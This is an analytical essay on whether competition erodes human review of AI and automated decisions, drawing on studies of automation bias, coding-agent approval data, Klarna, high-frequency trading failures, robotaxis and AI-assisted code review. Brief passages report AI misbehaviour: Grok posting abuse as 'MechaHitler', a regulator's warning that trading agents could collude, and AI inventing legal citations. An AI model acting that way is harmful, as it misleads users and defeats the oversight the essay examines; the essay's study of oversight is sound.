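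The third obstacle is in the software. While the accountant approved payments, the system needed a list of pending ones and a way to wait for her. Once nobody uses the list, engineers have a reason to remove it. Other systems then come to depend on the speed. The warehouse ships goods within a second of payment, and a customer's software orders more stock as soon as the goods ship. To put a pause back, the company would have to change all of these systems, including some it doesn't own. It could avoid this fairly easily by keeping the list and leaving it empty. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, is close to this arrangement, since a user who has turned on automatic approval can turn it off again, though programmers who stop approving each step may get used to the pace.

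These obstacles make companies less likely to bring reviewers back, but they don't rule it out. At $55 a check, a company breaks even on human review when the system gets about 0.18% of payments wrong. If rebuilding the list and training new staff adds $45 to each check for the first two years, a company that has dropped its reviewers will bring them back only if the error rate exceeds about 0.33%. Between the two rates, a company will keep reviewers it already has but won't bring them back once it has dropped them. Above 0.33%, it should consult reviewers in either case. The fifth premise therefore holds only if the cost of bringing reviewers back grows at least as fast as the damage from not consulting them, which isn't guaranteed.

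### Automation bias

A person who sees a decision may still not judge it. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for relying too much on automated advice, and "algorithm aversion" for rejecting automated advice that deserves trust. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested for both among 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries, who were all aged 25 or under and had some university education.

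Each participant judged whether ten aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, and had seven or ten seconds for each one. In most trials they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the recommendation was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

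In the easier trials with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. In just the trials where the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser was well tested, but this made almost no difference to the public.

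Kahn and colleagues think that military education and training with AI may explain the gap, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing between two options. However, practice scores did not predict who followed wrong advice. This is weak evidence, from a small number of trials, against the idea that reviewers become gullible because they have lost their skill.

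The cadets reportedly rejected right advice in about 44% of trials and the public in 45%, far more often than either group followed wrong advice. These figures probably overstate algorithm aversion. The cadets' results cover 516 trials, which seems to be nearly every easy trial with AI advice, since 236 cadets each had five easy rounds and four in nine of those rounds came with advice, or about 524 in total. A cadet who was already right and kept her answer would therefore count as having rejected the advice.

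The experiment also differed from a reviewer's job because the advice was wrong about half the time and the cadets typically finished in 12 minutes. An accountant who has spent six months checking a system that is right 99 times in 100 has much less reason to stay alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Reviewers may therefore pay less attention just as the AI gets good enough for managers to consider fewer checks. A reviewer who never changes anything then looks like an unnecessary expense, even if the AI made errors that the reviewer missed.

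Sometimes the AI would do better alone. Suppose a reviewer corrects 60% of the AI's mistakes but also overturns 2% of its correct decisions. If the AI is wrong in 10 cases out of 100, she removes six mistakes and adds about two. If it is wrong in only one case out of 100, she removes 0.6 of a mistake on average and still adds about two. With these numbers, her reviews do more harm than good once the AI's error rate is below about 3%. This assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad and that she reviews every case, not only flagged ones. The West Point experiment can't show whether a real system's error rate is low enough for this to happen, because the researchers chose how often the advice was wrong.

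### What experienced users of coding agents do

Experienced users of Claude Code turn on automatic approval more often than beginners do, but they also interrupt the agent more often, which Anthropic takes as a sign of active monitoring. The technology site The Decoder read the same data less favourably, saying experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, had hung or was doing too much. Experienced users interrupt in around 9% of turns, where a turn is the stretch of work between the user's instruction and the agent's next stop. If they do so for the same reasons as other users, they supply context or a correction in about 3% of turns. This could be nearly all the turns that needed correcting or a small fraction of them, because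 Anthropic did not count the errors that users missed.

Some of the change may also have little to do with growing trust. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, so part of the shift is people changing a setting they never chose. Those who reach 750 sessions may have been more comfortable with the agent from the start than other users.

The longest periods of unattended work also grew. Anthropic found that the duration exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, before falling somewhat. The median turn hardly changed, staying at around 45 seconds. The longest turns did not suddenly get longer when new models came out, which suggests that users' habits and ambitions contributed to the rise along with the models' abilities.

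Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is consistent with people intervening less because the agent needed less help. But Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, so an error that both it and the user missed could count as a success.

### Where the drift could stop

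An optimist can accept all of this and still say that people kept control where it matters. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of the agent's requests for permission, and that constant requests lead to "approval fatigue". Someone who approves a hundred steps by reflex has less control than someone who watches the work and stops the one step that would delete a database. On this view, people lose little control by giving up step-by-step approval, and delegation stops at selective consultation because the remaining questions are worth asking.

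Software is a favourable case for this view because, as Anthropic points out, people can test code and compare versions before they release it. But checking a legal opinion or a diagnosis may take as much expertise as producing it, so a person who only watches such work may not notice when to step in.

Organisations could find out whether people still have control by measuring how they review:

| Measure | If people keep control | If review has become nominal |
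|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Rises when the system gets worse and falls when it improves | Stays about the same whatever the system does |
| Share of errors caught | Holds up as volume grows | Falls as volume grows |
| Time per review | Longer for difficult or expensive cases | A few seconds for every case |

An override rate alone is weak evidence of how well people review requests. Users who accept 93% of requests may be rejecting exactly the 7% that were wrong, or they may be clicking almost at random. The share of errors caught is more informative but harder to measure, because the records don't show errors that nobody noticed. To estimate it, an organisation has to plant some errors or recheck a random sample. Suppose the accountant rejects five payments that were indeed wrong and approves 1,000 others. A careful recheck of 200 of those finds four mistakes, which suggests about 20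 among all 1,000. She has therefore caught five of about 25 errors, or 20%. If she caught 60% a year ago, the company has lost most of the benefit of her review even though its procedure is the same.

### Klarna's return to human agents

A company that has delegated work to AI can return at least some of it to people, as Klarna did. In February 2024 it announced that a chatbot built with OpenAI was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service workers. Fortune (2024) reported that the chatbot handled two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. Fifteen months later, Klarna was recruiting people again. Ivanova reports that its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and the result was "lower quality". He wanted customers to know that they could always reach a human if they wanted to.

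Klarna's reversal was small at first. It had taken on two freelance agents and still did not replace most employees who left. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company was "very much still AI-first". The chatbot's workload also kept growing, and by the third-quarter 2025 results it was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million, according to CX Dive (2025).

Klarna's new arrangement looks like selective consultation. March's (2025) *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* quotes Siemiatkowski explaining that AI often handles basic tasks, such as checking a payment's status, more efficiently than people do, while customers with complex problems tend to be more satisfied with a skilled agent. PYMNTS's *Klarna Promises Customers 'Human Connection' Amid AI Adoption* describes an "always human" initiative that gives employees more time for difficult cases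 and complaints. Klarna's earlier arrangement may have been similar. When the technology writer Gergely Orosz tried the chatbot in 2024, he found that it repeated the company's documents and quickly passed him to human support.

Klarna was well placed to reverse course. Customers notice bad service immediately and can complain or leave, so the company bore much of the harm. It could also hire customer service agents fairly easily, and a chat can pause while a person takes over. A lender whose AI wrongly rejects applicants has less reason to return to human decisions, because the applicants may never learn that the decision was wrong. Klarna's promise has the same weakness because it depends on customers asking for a human, and those who don't realise that the chatbot has misled them will not ask.

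It is also unclear who will be able to reach a human in the long run. Siemiatkowski told Semafor that a real person on the line would become "a VIP thing" that customers may pay extra for, but CX Dive reports that he has also said Klarna should offer a human connection to everyone who wants it. If human contact did become a premium service, competition would have preserved consultation only for customers who pay for it.

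## Financial trading, where humans left individual decisions

Financial trading is probably the clearest past case of competition removing humans from decisions. Traders who waited as long as Klarna's customers can wait for a human agent would usually find that the price had changed. People on trading floors and at desks still handled most financial transactions in the 1990s and early 2000s, but the main markets are now almost entirely electronic.

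### Why the first to react wins

Market makers are firms that post quotes, which are standing offers to buy or sell a share at a stated price. Suppose a market maker offers to sell the same share for £100.02 on two exchanges, and the price on the first jumps to £100.10. While the old offer is still open on the second exchange, anyone who buys there gains 8 pence a share at the market maker's expense. The market maker's computer detects the same jump and tries to cancel the offer. The exchange processes messages one at a time, so the buyer whose order arrives first takes the whole profit, unless the cancellation gets there before it.

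Traders call this latency arbitrage, or "sniping" stale quotes. It takes no secret information and very little judgement, since every firm watching can see that the old price is wrong. A person who approves each order is therefore too slow to buy before the offer is gone or, as a market maker, to cancel her own offer before somebody takes it.

Budish, Cramton and Shim, in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), blame the design of exchanges for the race to trade faster. An exchange that handles orders one by one has to put one firm first, even if several receive the same news at the same moment and use identical equipment. There is always a profit in being slightly faster, so firms buy microwave links, specialised hardware and space next to the exchange's computers. The economists estimated that one such trade, between futures on the S&P 500 share index and a fund that tracks it, was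 worth about $75 million a year. *A Market Design Perspective HFT Debate*, a slide presentation of their argument, adds that the race does not eliminate these profits, because even when every firm becomes faster, the first to reach an outdated quote still gains.

### How much the races are worth

Ordinary market data leave out failed orders, so they show who won a race but not that anyone lost it. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, obtained the full record of messages from the London Stock Exchange for nine weeks in autumn 2015, including failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel. They found that:

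- the average share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, had 537 races a day, about one a minute;
- in the most common kind of race, the winner beat the next firm by 5 to 10 millionths of a second;
- races accounted for about 22% of trading volume in these shares;
- six firms won 82% of the races;
- the average race was worth only about £2, but the total at stake in the world's stock markets was around $5 billion a year.

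A trader who needs one second to read a price and click is 100,000 times too slow to compete on a margin of 10 microseconds, and better training or a better screen would not close that gap.

The same data show that firms can lose races and stay in business. Firms outside the top six supplied about 58% of the quotes that racers took. In Aquilina and colleagues' model, a slower firm can break even if the gap between its buying and selling prices is wide enough to cover its losses to faster firms. Investors pay for the race through slightly worse prices. The researchers put this cost at about 0.53 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the value traded outside races, or £530 on a £10 million purchase. A pension fund can easily afford that, and its committee can spend a month deciding whether to buy. Competition removed people from reacting to price changes but put much less pressure on decisions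 about what to own.

Some of this automation might have happened without competition. When a decision is worth £2 on average, paying a person to check it makes no sense, even for a firm with no rivals. Investors also gained, because trading became cheaper. Most of that fall in costs seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms were competing over microseconds.

### The Flash Crash

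On 6 May 2010, a mutual fund group decided to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500, to offset the risk on shares it held. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the trader could have sold them as a block, given them to a broker or managed the sale personally, but chose an algorithm. Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated what followed. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, quote the regulators' account, which gives these times (US Eastern):

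| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The algorithm starts selling. It aims for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. |
| 2:32 to 2:45 | It sells about 35,000 contracts as prices fall rapidly. |
| 2:45:28 | Orders to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, under 1% of the level that morning. The exchange's automatic safeguard pauses trading. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-mini price stabilises and soon starts to recover. |
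| 2:40 to 3:00 | In more than 300 other securities, over 20,000 trades go through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its price before the drop. |

FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the E-mini lost 5% within four and a half minutes. Some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000, and exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 of the trades, according to Kiplinger's *Lessons from the May 6 Flash Crash*. Much of the damage was therefore reversible, though Kiplinger describes a lasting loss of confidence among ordinary investors.

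The algorithm followed its instructions. A person had decided to sell and had chosen a method with no minimum price. Someone watching the sale could have stopped it at a 5% loss, and a price limit would have done so automatically. The firms on the other side also seem to have behaved as usual. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. Together with slower intermediaries, they never held more than 6,000 contracts net, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000.

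### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, suffered a simpler failure on 1 August 2012. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes how it happened. Knight was installing new software on eight servers, and a technician missed one, which still held an old program unused since 2003. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on the old program, so when customers' orders arrived with that setting, the eighth server ran the old program. Knight had also moved the function that signaled to the old program that an order was complete, so the program kept sending orders.

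Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, roughly 1,500 a second. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold another $3.15 billion it had not meant to sell. It lost over $460 million, about $10 million a minute.

Knight's staff were supposed to monitor its trading. The system sent them 97 e-mails about the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The firm's main risk-monitoring tool relied entirely on a person watching it and gave no automatic warnings. It also did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff noticed the growing positions at the opening but couldn't quickly tell where they came from. While trying to fix the problem, Knight removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which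 activated the old code there too.

A human was nominally on the loop but lacked the information to intervene in time. A simple automatic limit would have worked far better. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. At that morning's average pace, the account would have passed the limit in about a second.

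Knight's failure also suggests that bearing the harm they cause may not be enough to make firms careful. Its orders gave other investors worse prices, but Knight itself lost $460 million. The SEC said the failure could have been prevented by having a second person check the installation, which would have cost very little compared with the loss. Knight had not required that check, presumably because nobody there thought such a loss was likely.

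### Limits and halts

US rules required automatic limits before Knight's failure. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010. It requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls designed to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, are clearly wrong in price or size, or look like duplicates. Brokers must review these controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify them every year. In its first case under the rule, the SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million, less than 3% of what the firm had already lost.

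Under the rule, people set the limits beforehand and computers apply them fast enough to keep up with the trading. No person has to approve any order. Because every broker with market access must have these controls, a careful broker does not lose business to one that skips them, at least if the SEC enforces the rule. So the fourth premise, that nobody can bind the rivals, is false for this kind of oversight within one national market.

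Trading halts bring people closer to the decisions. After the Flash Crash, the SEC worked with exchanges on pauses for individual shares whose prices had moved too far. CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton called for "deep breath mechanisms" in the *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings*. US stock markets now also have market-wide circuit breakers, which can stop trading temporarily or for the rest of the day, as Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) explains.

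The five-second pause in the Flash Crash suggests that even a very short halt can help. The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), said the pause gave market participants time to enter, change or cancel orders, and that this led to the recovery. Five seconds is a long time for a computer but hardly enough for a person to find out why prices are falling, so the pause does not show that human judgement caused the recovery. The pause covered only E-mini futures. Many individual shares kept falling after futures trading resumed, and CME urged regulators to require similar pauses and uniform price limits across markets.

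### Slowing the contest

A halt interrupts trading only when something has gone wrong, but regulators and exchanges can also change the everyday rules so that being first is worth less. In the two-firm game, both firms skipped consultation with a = 8, c = 2 and sH = 6. If a rule change cut a, the business a firm takes from its rival by skipping, to 3, a firm that stopped consulting would gain 3 + 2 = 5 and lose 6, and its profit would fall from 48 to 47. Each firm would therefore consult without being required to. The same is true whenever a is below 4, with c and sH unchanged.

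One advantage of this approach is that no one has to inspect the firms. A regulator that orders human review must check whether reviewers read what they approve. If competition between firms is slower, each firm has its own reason to make the review useful.

Budish and colleagues propose frequent batch auctions, in which an exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and process them together at a single price. In the earlier example, the market maker would usually have time to cancel the stale offer at £100.02. If it didn't, the buyers would have to outbid one another, and most of the 8 pence would go back to the market maker. A firm with a 10-microsecond lead would benefit only if the news came in the last 10 microseconds before an auction, which would happen about one time in 10,000. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending latency arbitrage would cut investors' cost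 of trading by 17%. In a letter to the CFTC, Budish and colleagues also argue that batching would make small flash crashes less likely.

Speed bumps, which briefly delay orders arriving at an exchange, are a more modest change. The same delay for every message would leave the fastest firm in front, so a speed bump protects market makers only if their cancellations or price updates can avoid it. Several exchanges proposed speed bumps between 2015 and 2019, including the Chicago Stock Exchange and the London Metal Exchange. Aquilina and colleagues note that regulators still have no broad consensus on what to do about latency arbitrage. The fastest traders profit from it, and exchanges sell them fast data feeds and nearby computer space, so both have little reason to want a change.

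However, neither reform would bring back a person who approves each order. Someone who needs ten seconds to decide would miss a hundred auctions. Batching reduces a fast computer's advantage over a slower one, but barely reduces a computer's advantage over a person. Human approval would be competitive only if the interval between auctions were longer than a person takes to answer, which for shares could mean minutes. Many investors would dislike that, and some would probably trade elsewhere. The general idea is more promising for decisions where a delay of an hour or a day does little harm and firms hurry mainly because their rivals do.

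### How far the example carries

Trading supports the claim that competition reduces human consultation much better than the claim that it ends it. People who expect competition to remove humans can fairly point to the fastest markets, where algorithms place individual orders without human approval. A firm that brought back human approval while its rivals did not would lose races to trade first, and human supervisors sometimes react too slowly, as Knight's did. But after decades of unusually strong competitive pressure, people still decide what many funds own, set the limits on algorithms and can halt the market.

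Trading is an extreme case, because few contests outside it are decided by microseconds. A lender that takes an hour to answer an applicant may lose some customers to one that answers at once, but it won't lose them all, whereas the second firm in a latency race loses the whole prize. Shares in a company are also identical, so a computer can tell from the price alone that a quote is stale. With loan applications and medical scans, which vary, a person may notice something that wins the customer or prevents an expensive mistake.

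Losses in trading are mostly money, and exchanges can cancel the worst trades. This makes it fairly safe to let computers act first and have people review the results later. A hospital, by contrast, cannot undo an operation. Automated bidding for online advertisements probably shares most of these features with trading. Some kinds of combat are also fast, but their losses cannot be reversed.

### AI trading agents

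The algorithms in these examples follow rules that people wrote for a narrow task. An AI agent could also choose the strategy, taking over some of the decisions that people kept. St. Clair (2026) reports in *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* that traders think the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships will protect their jobs for a while. Traders have an obvious interest in believing this, but there is also less pressure to choose a strategy quickly. A fund that takes a week to choose one can spend another hour asking someone about it.

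Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). In the United States, the CFTC scheduled a panel for 28 October 2026 on whether and how its rules should apply when agents trade for market participants (EconoTimes, *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading*, 2026).

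Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) went further in guidance published that November. Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms* reports that banks already use agents to move money and make investment decisions. The FCA holds firms and their senior managers responsible for what these agents do, even when another company supplies them. It expects firms to understand how much autonomy the agents have and to have controls that can manage risks "in real time and in stress situations". As reported, the FCA asks for effective oversight and suitable arrangements for escalating problems, but not for human approval of each transaction. A firm could meet much of this standard with automatic limits and a person who can stop the agent, provided that this person, unlike Knight's staff, can see what is happening and knows when to stop it.

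## Companies that deploy AI in ordinary business

In most businesses outside financial trading, a firm that consults a person may lose some customers to a quicker or cheaper rival, but it can keep others who worry about mistakes. Suppose two firms use AI to draft contracts for small companies. One delivers within minutes for $40, and the other has a lawyer read every draft and delivers the next day for $150. Some clients will choose the cheaper draft, but others will pay for the lawyer, especially if a bad contract has cost them money before. Competition forces the second firm to drop the lawyer only if too few clients pay for her review to cover her salary. In the two-firm game, this depends on *a*, the amount of business a firm takes from its rival by skipping review, and *a* could be large, small or negative.

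### Why careless AI may not pay

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that market forces will mostly keep people in control, because "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense". They expect a growing share of human work to consist of telling AI systems what to do and overseeing them, much as many factory workers now monitor machines and deal with breakdowns. They accept that firms will always be tempted to let AI carry out larger tasks from end to end, but think the risk of expensive errors will deter them.

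This argument is plausible where the firm pays for its errors, as Klarna did when customers noticed worse service. It is less reassuring about the future, because a company whose AI makes fewer errors can save money by dropping routine checks. The argument is therefore a stronger case for keeping some form of human control than for keeping any particular reviewer's job. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably agree, since they don't defend human approval of every action.

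Narayanan and Kapoor accept that firms sometimes compete by cutting corners on safety. Their examples include American steamboats in the 19th century, mines and meatpacking plants in the 19th and early 20th, and garment factories and aviation in the early 20th. Companies in these industries could leave others to bear the cost of accidents, and customers found it hard to judge how safe a product was. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the race ends once regulation makes companies bear these costs. A regulator can inspect how companies work, make them liable for the harm they cause, or require labels and certificates so that customers know what they are buying.

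In the two-firm game, liability raises s, the share of the harm that falls on the firm, and can raise it enough to make skipping review unprofitable. But the historical examples also suggest that the remedy can take a long time, and people are hurt in the meantime. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that regulators could act too late if firms adopted AI very quickly, though as of 2025 they had seen no such rush in high-stakes work.

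Firms can also make AI safer without consulting people. A firm that bears the full cost of its errors will look for the cheapest way to prevent them, which may be better testing, a second AI system or a limit on what the first one can do. It will ask a person only where that works better. Regulation can therefore stop competition from lowering safety standards and still leave very few people reviewing decisions.

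Narayanan and Kapoor cite social media as a case that went badly. TikTok put pressure on its competitors to rely more on algorithms that choose what users see, and regulators were slow to act. People can usually trace a car crash to the car, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. It is much harder to show that a feed harmed a teenager, and researchers still disagree about how much harm feeds do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some future non-military uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

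Many ordinary business decisions seem closer to social media in this respect. If an AI wrongly rejects a good job applicant, she may never learn of the mistake, and the company never sees the work she would have done. A customer wrongly refused a refund may never learn of the mistake either. Companies would therefore face little market pressure to keep a person involved.

### Self-driving cars

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence that safety is good for business comes from four companies that developed self-driving cars. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, reportedly had a strong safety culture and expanded cautiously. Cruise expanded more aggressively and had a worse safety record. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax about safety, and critics often accused Tesla of using its customers as testers. By 2025 Waymo was ahead, Cruise was about to shut down, Uber had sold its unit,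 and Tesla faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety caused much of this difference.

Four companies are too few to establish that safety leads to commercial success. If the two were unrelated, the safest of four companies would still be the most successful one time in four. Waymo also had a rich parent company that could afford to wait, which may explain both its caution and its survival. The best evidence for a causal link is that Cruise fell behind partly because it lost its licence. But a regulator made that decision, so it is better evidence that governments can stop a race to the bottom than that customers will.

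Waymo's lead has since grown in absolute terms. According to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, Waymo grew from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, and from a few markets to 15. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites regulators' data showing 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026. Waymo's cars had no passenger for nearly half of the miles they drove there, so we can't tell from the number of rides whether the business is profitable.

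Unlike Cruise, Tesla still runs robotaxis, which makes the comparison less clear than it looked in 2025. Tesla reported no injuries in 3.11 million driverless miles between January and mid-October 2026, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026). That figure leaves out miles driven with a safety monitor, and it is too small to support much of a conclusion about deaths, which are rare per mile even with human drivers. UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight US crashes in two months* (2026) counts 43 crash reports for Tesla's robotaxis, with a median speed of 1 mile an hour just before the crash. The cars mostly drive slowly, in limited areas and away from highways. Tesla has therefore not shown that a less cautious company can match Waymo's service.

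A deeper problem with using this example as evidence about consultation is that a driverless car itself removes the human. Waymo, the company that did best, had removed the driver from half a million rides a week. A company that kept a driver in every car would be an ordinary taxi firm, with drivers' wages to pay. Waymo's success suggests that customers and regulators reward safe driving, but not that they reward companies for consulting people.

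Waymo and Tesla both still use remote human staff, but in different ways. UA.News' *Five Tesla robotaxi crashes recorded during remote control* (2026) describes a letter in which Waymo told a US senator that its remote staff do not drive the cars. They make recommendations, which the car's system can accept or reject. This is closer to advice than consultation, because the staff cannot overrule the car. Tesla's remote operators can take control, and five of its reported crashes happened after they did. Most were scrapes, such as hitting a dumpster at about 1 mile an hour. Tesla does not disclose how often its operators take control, so outsiders cannot tell whether remote control makes crashes more or less likely.

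On this evidence, Tesla gives people more power over its cars than Waymo does, although Narayanan and Kapoor consider Waymo the safer company. Speed helps explain why more human control doesn't necessarily make a car safer. A car at 65 miles an hour would travel nearly 480 feet if a remote operator took five seconds to understand a problem and respond. Remote staff can help a car that has stopped behind a concrete mixer, but they would respond too late to decide whether a moving car should brake for a child.

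СЕГА's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026), a Bulgarian newspaper report, says that in November 2026 a California regulator banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after two incidents that month. In one, three cars entered a construction zone. In the other, a car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere it offered them, including outside California, and continued testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

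This counts against the fifth premise, that organisations seldom reverse steps towards autonomy. Waymo could reverse this one because it still had cars with steering wheels and people trained to use them. The state could force the reversal because it licenses the cars and the danger was obvious. Even so, the California authorities said similar incidents had occurred on 18 May, nearly six months before the ban. A regulator with less power, or one dealing with harm that is harder to see, would presumably take longer.

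### Do the boldest users set the pace?

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by forecasters who expect very rapid AI progress. The two sides disagree partly about how quickly people adopt AI where mistakes are serious. Narayanan and Kapoor had reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as estimating the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Most used simple statistical methods that are decades old. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a hospital tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that missed two thirds of the cases.

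The AI Futures Project replies that Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most cautious users, and that the most aggressive users will determine how fast AI is adopted. One study found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, even though hospitals may be slow to buy a sepsis tool. Another found that AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year, and in a large survey of programmers, 62% used AI to help write code. Much of this use happened without an institution's approval, and sometimes against its rules.

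The reply also gives an example of a serious error that did not drive users away. After an update in 2025, Grok, the AI system built into the social network X, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. Its owner took it down and soon restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions. This is a fair objection to the idea that markets punish careless AI, but the example comes from social media, where Narayanan and Kapoor already expect market forces to be weak. Most users also lost nothing when Grok insulted somebody else.

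The adoption figures show that people start using AI quickly, not that they stop making the decisions. One of the reply's contributors, a doctor, describes colleagues who type in a treatment plan and ask the AI whether they have missed anything. These colleagues have already made a decision, so the AI is an additional reviewer. Lawyers who filed documents citing cases that an AI had invented are a better example of lost consultation, since they had the authority to check but didn't.

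The surveys also measure how many people use AI, not how much of their work depends on it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project responds that hours are a poor measure because a single session can decide something important. It gives the example of reports that AI may have produced the formula behind the 2025 US tariff rates, which the government denied. Both points seem right, but we can't learn from either how often a person reviewed the AI's output.

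The boldest users of AI can force others to follow only if they can take enough business from them. The winner of a trading race can take everything, but a clinic that lets AI make diagnoses unchecked cannot, because it has room for only so many patients. A nearby clinic can keep its doctors as long as enough patients prefer them. Software could be a stronger competitor than another clinic. The reply quotes people online who recommend skipping the doctor and asking ChatGPT. If many patients did this, clinics that kept human review would lose business to a service that costs almost nothing and has no capacity limit.

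Employees who adopt AI on their own may also stop reading its output, even if company rules require a person to check it, because they want to finish early or outperform their colleagues. Competition between workers could then reduce review to a formality even in a company with no serious rivals. This is hard to detect from outside, and managers may not know about it.

The two sides are partly talking about different organisations. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that industry faces more barriers, especially where companies must build robots or refit factories. Its forecast depends mainly on AI developers, governments and armed forces. The forecast could therefore be right about those organisations while Narayanan and Kapoor are right about most other employers.

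### What happened to code review

Software companies provide the best measurements so far because their systems record who wrote, reviewed and approved each change. A programmer usually submits changes as a pull request, a request for colleagues to inspect the code before it becomes part of the product. This counts as consultation under the definition used here.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025, and the company attributed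 about 90% of pull requests to AI. When the researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same month, they arrived at a more cautious estimate that AI increased pull requests by a factor of 1.46.

The company's total number of pull requests grew even more, to 3.1 times the earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The table shows how review changed. Its last two columns are approximate because they apply the study's percentages to the growth in pull requests, starting from 100.

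| Pull requests | Share before | Share after | Number before | Number after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |
| Reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% | 19 | 260 |

People therefore reviewed more code than before, but the amount of code that no colleague reviewed grew about ninefold. Much of the extra human review was thin. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading, but nominal review would produce the same pattern.

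The company sent more of the work to AI reviewers after human review fell behind the growing volume. Late in the period, it also began approving some pull requests automatically. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept pace by routing work around human review rather than by reviewing faster. After accounting for the size of the change, they found no sign that people were less likely to review AI-written code than other code from the same author in the same month.

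Any losses to the company are harder to identify. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change, often a sign that something went wrong, fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The share of pull requests that the company accepted fell from 91% to 85%, which the researchers describe as essentially flat. They interpret the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss security flaws, outages and hard-to-maintain code.

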